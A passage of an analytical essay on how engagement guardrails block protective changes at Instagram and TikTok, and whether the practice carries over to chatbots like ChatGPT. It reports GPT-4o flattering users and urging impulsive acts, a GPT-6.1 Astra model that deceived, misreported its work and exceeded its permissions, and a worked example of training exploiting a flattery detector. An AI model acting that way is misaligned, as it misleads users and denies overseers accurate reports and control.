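| Daily users | −0.09% (± 0.07) | +0.02% (± 0.16) |
| Sessions | −0.28% (± 0.21) | −0.34% (± 0.40) |
| Time spent | −0.29% (± 0.24) | −0.19% (± 0.49) |
| Comments | −2.1% (± 0.7) | −2.7% (± 1.0) |

The numbers in brackets are the margins of the confidence intervals. Every metric in the table fell significantly among all users, but the falls in sessions and time spent among teenagers, whom the change was meant to help, could have been due to chance.

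With a 1% margin, the change would pass a non-inferiority test on daily users, sessions and time spent. It would fail on revenue, because the true loss could have been as large as 1.9%. Spotify's rule would stop it on all five metrics, since Spotify also blocks any clear fall, however small.

After seven weeks, younger users who had the new version compared their likes with other people's less often than the control group did (an average answer of 2.44 against 2.64), and they cared less about how many likes they got. But they felt no better when they looked at their feeds (3.51 against 3.52), and they found it harder to see which posts were popular.

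Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram from March 2020, though they called it "a judgment call". They cited very favourable reactions from policymakers, journalists and academics. They advised against launching it on Facebook, where likes were "not a top concern for people". A later internal document gave the options of launching with some adjustments or blocking the launch because the feature had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021, 14 months after the recommended date, and left it off by default.

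*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* concludes that Meta put its commercial interests first. The document with the two options shows that managers considered a veto on commercial grounds, but not that revenue caused the delay. Instagram said it was giving users a choice because people and experts had found hidden counts "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". The survey supports the claim that reactions were mixed. Giving users a choice is a less convincing reason for leaving the feature off, because they would also have had a choice if Instagram had hidden the counts by default and let people bring them back.

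The decision not to launch on Facebook is easier to defend than the case study suggests. Younger Facebook users who tried the new version rated hidden counts as worse for themselves than the control group did, at 2.94 against 3.20 on a five-point scale. The case study reports these ratings in its appendix, while its main text says that teenagers on Facebook noticed benefits too.

The choice of default came up again at the Oakland trial. Jurors saw internal figures showing that only 1.8% of users had adopted "Take a Break", which reminds people to stop scrolling, and 8.7% had adopted a mode that silences notifications late at night. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reports that Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" without a default. George Volichenko, who had worked on Instagram's wellbeing team, testified that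 the team wanted "Take a Break" switched on automatically for younger teenagers (Fortune, 2026). His testimony doesn't establish that Instagram refused because of lost engagement. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the court that there are "no silver bullets" and that the company has to do many things that add up (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Private accounts for teenagers

The dispute over private accounts involves a much larger loss of engagement, but the evidence is less direct. Only approved followers can see what a private account posts. In 2020, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended making teenagers' accounts private by default, according to the lawsuit that LegalReader summarizes.

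Meta's growth team calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made teenagers' accounts private. *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary of the unsealed court documents by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, calls this the underlying reason that Meta left the accounts public. The number seems to be a forecast, not the result of an A/B test.

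After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* quotes an estimate from the plaintiffs' brief that a private default would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. That is almost two billion a year, or about 1,300 for each teenager the growth team expected to lose. The ratio is only a rough guide to the tradeoff Meta's managers faced, because unwanted interactions range from a tiresome message to an approach by a predator.

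They shelved the proposal, according to the brief. In March 2021 Instagram adopted a narrower version that made accounts private by default only for new users under 16. It also stopped adults from sending direct messages to minors who didn't follow them. Instagram extended the private default to all teenagers in 2024.

Meta can point to both steps as protections that it did introduce. According to JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023), when newspapers reported on the states' complaint in 2023, Meta said that it relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". Selective quotation is a real risk with a brief of this kind. The dates are more certain than the motive. Four years passed between the teams' recommendation and the default for all teenagers, and the growth forecast is one plausible explanation for the wait.

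### TikTok's sixty minutes

Only TikTok's case includes a stated maximum for how much use the company would accept losing. In March 2023 it introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for minors, which is really a prompt that users can easily bypass or turn off. TikTok said the aim was to help teenagers manage their time, according to Shepparton News' *TikTok aware of risks to teens, court document alleges*.

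Kentucky sued TikTok in 2024, and the state's lawyers failed to properly black out parts of the complaint that quote internal documents about TikTok's screen-time tool for teenagers. In an experiment, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

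If the complaint is accurate, this was an engagement guardrail with a margin of about 11 minutes. It didn't block anything, because the tool reduced use by far less than that. But the guardrail was incompatible with the tool's stated 60-minute limit, because bringing average use down to 60 minutes would have required a 45% cut, more than four times what TikTok was prepared to accept before reconsidering the design.

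The larger problem was how TikTok measured the success of its screen-time tool. It used three metrics, one of which OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Reducing teenagers' screen time was not among them, according to the complaint. A tool that barely reduces screen time can fully succeed by the public-trust metric, and no guardrail would reveal the failure. Kentucky says TikTok made no attempt to strengthen the tool after seeing the results.

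In TikTok's defence, helping people manage their time isn't quite the same as reducing it, and some teenagers may have found a reminder useful even if they kept watching. But in documents quoted by the Nebraska Attorney General's Office, TikTok staff wrote that young users "have minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". If so, a prompt they can dismiss was unlikely to help those who most needed it.

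### When lost use is a fair warning

When a protective change reduces use, companies have good reason to worry that it made the product worse. People who stop visiting may have lost something they valued, such as news or contact with friends. The users who wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks evidently valued it.

Tech Policy Press notes that critics, including Haugen, suggested a chronological feed as a way to improve Facebook. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that this feed substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms in the 2020 election experiment. An engagement guardrail would therefore have blocked it. On Facebook, blocking it would have been partly justified, because the feed showed less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources.

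A safety change can also be badly designed. Hiding like counts removed a signal that people used to decide what to read. One participant in Instagram's research said he would scroll past a meme but might stop and read it if it had a hundred thousand likes. Older users who tried the new version felt slightly worse about their feeds after three weeks, though most of the difference had gone by the seventh week.

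The argument is much stronger for large losses than for small ones. If a change drives away a tenth of a platform's users, something has probably gone wrong. But a 0.3% fall in time spent, as in Instagram's test, could easily come from people comparing their posts with other people's posts less often, which was the purpose of the change.

A company can learn more by surveying the people who received the change. If use falls while their ratings of the product rise, the change has probably removed time they didn't value. If both fall, blocking the change was the right decision. The survey has to include people who stopped using the product as well as those who still visit, or it will reach only users who didn't mind the change. The company can also run the test for several months to see whether use recovers.

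### Which limit gives way

Adding a second guardrail for users' protection doesn't settle these conflicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has two limits. A new version of the feed may lower visits by no more than 0.1%, and no more than six posts in every hundred may be ones that users call bad for the world. Engineers offer two alternatives to the current feed:

| Version | Bad posts per 100 | Change in visits |
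|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 10 | None |
| Weak demotion of many posts | 8 | None |
| Strong demotion of fewer posts | 5 | −0.8% |

No version meets both limits. If the limit on visits has priority, the company chooses the weak demotion, which is the best it can do for users without losing visits. If the limit on bad posts has priority, it chooses the strong demotion and accepts the loss of visits. The limits and test results are the same in both cases, so the choice depends only on which limit has priority.

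If the company hasn't set an order, it will probably keep the current feed, because neither alternative passed. Users then see ten bad posts in every hundred, more than under either order. This is a serious flaw in treating both limits as launch conditions. The current feed breaks the limit on bad posts, but the company doesn't have to fix it unless that limit also applies to the product already in use, as a floor would.

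Even when a company gives equal weight to limits on lost engagement and on harm to wellbeing, the one it can measure more precisely tends to have more influence on the decision. Instagram's test could detect a fall of less than 0.1% in daily users. Its survey had about 2,700 younger users in each group, so it could measure differences in their feelings only to within roughly 0.05 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes rarely move broad measures of wellbeing by more than that. Managers will therefore often see a definite loss of engagement but an uncertain benefit to users. The survey did clearly detect that people compared their likes less often, so a safety team has a better chance if it sets a limit on the specific harm it is trying to reduce.

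A company can't set a limit on a harm it doesn't measure, whatever order of priority it has announced. According to Fortune (2026), former Meta employee Arturo Béjar told the Oakland court that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users it suspected were under 13. The Tech Oversight Project also alleges in its summary that Meta halted a study after finding that people who left Facebook and Instagram for a week were less anxious, depressed and lonely.

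Meta's settlement with the states imposes a limit from outside the company. Young users will have a two-hour time limit by default, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. Meta's product teams can't waive it, even if sessions fall. The settlement applies only to Meta, and Platformer argues that other companies should have to make the same changes. Until they do, a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open another app, so Meta will lose that use but the teenager may not spend less time on apps overall.

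## Does the practice carry over to chat assistants?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in A/B tests, but over the weekend users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. One user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot told them the plan had promise. On Monday OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

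Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### An update that users preferred

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and each has a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

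OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and the model writes two answers:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 7 | 5 |
| Thumbs signal | 4 | 9 |
| Total if thumbs have a weight of 0.3 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
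| Total if thumbs have a weight of 0.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Adding another term to the sum can make the flattering answer win, even if the main signal keeps its full weight. A rule that the main signal must be at least 6 would have excluded that answer at any weight.

OpenAI had tested its changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It then combined them and reviewed the result through automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests, and a small A/B test. Only the safety tests could formally block a release, and they mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't part of the launch process.

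Some staff who tried the model said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks the biggest mistake was letting A/B tests and automated evaluations overrule the human testers.

The fullest press account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

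The other difference is what the A/B test measured. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among its usual metrics, but explains its decision by saying that users liked the model. According to four employees, the winning version, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to come back every day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

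OpenAI has since defended that measure publicly in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for, and that daily, weekly or monthly returns show the product is useful. Bing's engineers reasoned the same way about search. But people may return to a chatbot because it praises them, so HH would also have passed a guardrail on return visits.

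About two days of general use exposed the sycophancy that the A/B test had missed. One reason may be that people in the test mostly saw only their own conversations, so a compliment could seem sincere. After the release, they could compare examples online and see that everyone else was getting the same compliments. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

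### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

Even a guardrail on sycophancy could have stopped HH only for being more sycophantic than GG. A floor would have applied to GG too, so OpenAI might have had to choose between a model that flattered users and one that was worse at coding.

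GG remained the default through the spring and much of the summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't estimate a rate from the cases reporters could find, and some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot. OpenAI had little way to know how common such crises were, because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

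In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. As at Facebook, a change that protected users conflicted with the goal of increasing engagement.

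### What the wellbeing evaluations found

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was imperfect and the A/B tests looked good. The company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, show some of what it has done since.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced two evaluations. One tests for responses that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other tests responses to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Each consists of difficult conversations based on cases that earlier models had handled badly, and a language model judges whether the response breaks OpenAI's policies. By August 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users, whose messages depend on what the model says, and judging every response in the conversation.

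The table gives the share of responses that broke policy, which is one minus the published score.

| Model released | Evaluation | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 update | Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| | Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| | Mental health | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 update | Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% |
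| | Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| | Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |

The three releases used different versions of the tests, so figures can be compared only within a row. None of the figures is a rate for ordinary conversations, which are far less difficult than the tests.

The improvement in October 2025 is so large that much of it must be real. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update. But the evaluation also favoured the new version. If a company collects the questions that one model got wrong and tests a second model on them, the second will do better even if it is no better overall, because it gets different questions wrong.

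The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that its rate of bad responses about emotional reliance was almost four times that of the version it replaced, and that its rate for mental health had doubled. OpenAI described both as slight regressions and released the model, for reasons that deserve some weight. GPT-5.1 Instant was still much better than the August version of GPT-5, and an A/B test suggested a small improvement in real conversations about mental health. But the same test suggested a regression on emotional reliance, and OpenAI warned that neither result was statistically reliable.

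In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reported that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests, giving bad responses three times as often. OpenAI released it because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

That reasoning amounts to an inferiority test, in which a change passes unless the data show harm. OpenAI gives no margin, sample size or confidence interval for the online result. It explained in an earlier card that A/B tests have wide margins of error here because bad responses are very rare and the tests are relatively small.

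OpenAI estimated that about 0.02% of responses from the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol would break its mental health policy in ordinary use. By a rough calculation, a test starting from that rate would need about 39,000 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling, and about 390,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 50% increase. The real numbers would be higher because responses in the same conversation tend to resemble one another. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even the larger test is possible, but it would expose more people to a model that may be worse.

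### A bar without a number

OpenAI refers to its "safety bar" in several system cards, but it publishes the results without a passing score. Instead, it compares each model with a recent one. Like any guardrail whose baseline changes with the product, this comparison can miss a decline that happened in an earlier release. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the rate of bad responses was 2.3% for GPT-5.4, 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was thus only slightly worse than GPT-5.5, but about six times as bad as GPT-5.4. OpenAI produced all these scores with recent versions of the models, so they don't show what it knew when it released GPT-5.5. On mental health, GPT-5.5 was also much worse than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.6 Sol made up the loss.

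Outsiders can't easily judge how serious such falls are. Willison complains that the GPT-5.1 card gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmarks test, beyond the category names.

The July card also describes a promising method for estimating how a model will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI takes past conversations with the old model, has the new model rewrite the last response, and uses software to count violations. This gives the company a large sample without exposing anyone to the new model. OpenAI used it to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health than GPT-5.5. But the method won't reveal whether a new model slowly draws someone into a delusion over fifty messages, because the old model wrote all the earlier responses.

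There seems to be no public case of a wellbeing evaluation stopping a release at OpenAI. The company may have stopped some privately, since system cards accompany models it has decided to release, and engineers presumably discard many weak candidates early. The cards do show that a significant fall on a self-harm evaluation was not enough by itself to stop a release.

### Anthropic and outside testers

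Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, had an evaluation for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI found that it needed one. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. These results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's much higher scores, because each company chose its own test cases and definition of a good response. OpenAI also measures the share of individual messages that are acceptable, which is an easier standard than judging a whole conversation. If each message in a 20-message conversation independently has a 99% chance of being acceptable, only 82% of conversations will have no unacceptable messages.

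Outside tests are more useful for comparisons. In October 2025 a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, which advises families about technology, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, though its weak point was how it responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

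### The release that OpenAI did stop

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users about its work.

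The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to what OpenAI staff call "model laziness", giving up when a task becomes hard. The cancellation was therefore a true guardrail decision, which is hard to find in the published figures from Airbnb and Spotify.

The reports don't give the size of the failures, which may have been much larger than the fall on self-harm in August. OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had recently gained access to outside computer systems without permission. For both reasons, we can't conclude that the company cares about obedient agents but not about its users' mental health.

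There are still reasons to expect this kind of test to stop more releases than a wellbeing evaluation would. An engineer can identify a false report by comparing it with a log of what the agent did. The engineer would have to know how a person is living months later to tell whether a warm reply has made them dependent. Commercial incentives also differ, because customers don't want an agent that deletes the wrong files, but many do want a chatbot that makes them feel understood.

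OpenAI had also built a procedure for the first kind of failure. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model before GPT-6.1, describes alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend. A model must pass them before staff can use it widely inside the company. The card also reports better results on emotional reliance among users under 18.

### Checking a finished model or limiting its training

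A guardrail in an A/B test is a launch check. It is applied to a few finished versions, and in April 2025 only a handful of candidates reached the A/B test. If every candidate is bad, the check can only reject them all. A company can also use a limit as a training constraint, so that the model learns to stay within it, which can produce a good version.

The drawback is that training searches very hard for responses that score well, including responses that score well only because the measure is wrong. Suppose OpenAI had software that catches 90% of obvious flattery but only 20% of subtle flattery, and suppose a model flatters in 10% of its responses:

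| | Before training against the software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious flattery | 9% of responses | 0% |
| Subtle flattery | 1% | 10% |
| Flattery that the software detects | 8.3% | 2% |
| Actual flattery | 10% | 10% |

The software would have correctly rejected the first model if it had been used as a launch check with a limit of 2%. When the same software is used as a training constraint, the resulting model just meets the limit but flatters people as often as before, because training rewards the model for exploiting errors that did little damage in a launch check.

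At Facebook, publishers and political parties took months to learn what the ranking rewarded. In training, the model itself learns what is rewarded, and one run can try far more responses than any publisher could write. This is a strong argument against maximizing a predicted wellbeing score, because training would keep favoring responses whose wellbeing the predictor overestimates. A constraint creates that pressure only while the limit is restricting the model's responses.

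The distinction between checks and constraints is less clear in practice. If a model fails a check and engineers retrain it until it passes, the check has become a slow kind of constraint. OpenAI describes measuring a risk in sensitive conversations and then training the model to reduce it. This is sensible, but if developers train on the same cases they use to measure the risk, the score will improve more than the model's behavior.

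The usual protection is to keep some tests out of training. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. One automated attacker supplied training examples, while half the test prompts came from another attacker not used in training. A wellbeing constraint would need the same separation. For example, one set of psychiatrists could help train the model and another could judge the result.

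### How a penalty can enforce a limit

The standard way to train under a constraint is the Lagrange multiplier method. Let R be the average reward, C the average harm score, and d the most harm that the company will accept. The training tries to maximize

R − λ(C − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of harm. In an ordinary weighted sum an engineer chooses this price once. Here the software keeps adjusting it:

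new λ = max(0, old λ + step × (C − d))

Suppose that the limit d is 2%, λ starts at 1 and the step size is 20. If 5% of responses are harmful, λ rises to 1.6, so harmful responses are penalized more heavily. If the rate then falls to 3%, λ still rises, but only to 1.8. Once the rate reaches 1.5%, λ drops to 1.7, which gives reward slightly more relative weight in training. An engineer has to choose the limit but doesn't have to guess the value of λ that will achieve it.

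Dai, Pan and colleagues applied this to a language model in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and asked people which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful. A single question would have mixed the two, since an insulting answer can be useful and a refusal can be harmless but useless. They trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then fine-tuned Alpaca to be as helpful as possible while keeping predicted harm below a limit. They did this three times, collecting new judgments in each round.

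The share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers compared the method with seven fixed penalties whose weights ranged from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still balanced the two less well than the adjustable multiplier.

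This is encouraging for floors because it shows that an explicit limit can work in language models as well as in simulated robots. But the harm in this experiment, such as insults or instructions for a crime, was mostly visible in a single response, and emotional dependence usually isn't. The new judgments in each round probably mattered as well, since they let the harm model learn about behavior that had emerged in the last round of training.

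Averages can hide harm in chat assistants too. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a model can meet a limit on average harm by being overcautious with some prompts and unsafe with others. Suppose a score above zero means harmful. If 90 responses score −1 and ten score 5, the average is −0.4, and the model passes despite ten harmful answers. Their method applies the limit to every prompt, so extra caution on one can't offset harm on another, much as Meta's expected loss counts every rise in a metric as zero. Counting the negative scores in the example as zero raises the average to 0.5, so the model fails.

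In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used multipliers for a different purpose. They trained a model on several reward scores and found that raising each score improved the responses only up to a point, then made them worse. They used constraints to keep the training from pushing any score past that point. A company could treat a wellbeing proxy the same way, requiring a decent score but giving the model no extra reward for an exceptional one. It would still need some better measure of wellbeing to find out where the proxy stops being useful.

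### What differs when the product is a conversation

A feed shows the same post to thousands of people, so journalists and researchers can see much of what it promotes. Conversations with an assistant are private. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 came to light quickly because it was funny and people shared it, but someone who believes a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe may tell nobody. Privacy also limits what the company can study. When OpenAI simulates ordinary use, it analyses only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models, and they may differ from those who refuse. Privacy weakens the case for a floor and for a maximized target about equally, since outsiders can't verify either. But people tell assistants things they would never reveal by clicking on a post, so a company with permission can look for direct statements of distress instead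 of guessing from usage.

Assistants also produce few natural signals of wellbeing. HH did better on both thumbs ratings and return visits. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, but the result is still a good reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit.

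Strong attachment doesn't show that a version is good for people either. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at perhaps 100,000 people. Some protested that the newer model wasn't on their wavelength. This group would probably have rated GPT-4o very highly in a satisfaction survey. The lack of good signals is worst for a target that is being maximized, because training pushes the model toward whatever signal is used. It is less of a problem for a floor, since a company can use several crude measures as alarms without rewarding the model for scoring higher on them. But the company still has to decide what level of each measure should trigger the alarm.

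Harm can also build up over months, and companies replace assistants so often that such harm is harder to observe. Less than ten months separated GPT-5.1 from GPT-6 Astra, with several other models and updates in between. If harm built up as slowly as it did with Pandora's advertisements, a company might replace its assistant more than once before the full effect of any version appeared. A holdout would mean keeping people on an old model for a year, perhaps one the company already considers less safe. The people who stayed with GPT-4o couldn't serve as a holdout because they had chosen to stay.

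This weakens both approaches as rules for deciding whether to launch a particular model. The problem is especially bad for a maximized target, which needs feedback on individual responses and so will rely on how people feel at the time. A floor on the overall level can still work if the company surveys its users every month, whichever model they are using, though it often wouldn't learn which version caused a drop.

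Finally, the most serious harm may fall on very few people. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. But if a new model lowered the wellbeing of all 560,000 by two standard deviations, a large drop, the average over all users would fall by only 0.0014 standard deviations, and a tiny improvement for everyone else would cancel it.

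This counts as heavily against a floor under average wellbeing as against maximizing the average, but it strengthens the case for limiting the number of people in serious trouble. If software could recognize them reliably, a random sample of about 270,000 users would be enough to measure a share of 0.07% to within 0.01 percentage points. But recognizing them reliably is difficult. If the software wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand, false alarms will outnumber real cases, and clinicians would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations before the company could know whether it had broken its limit.
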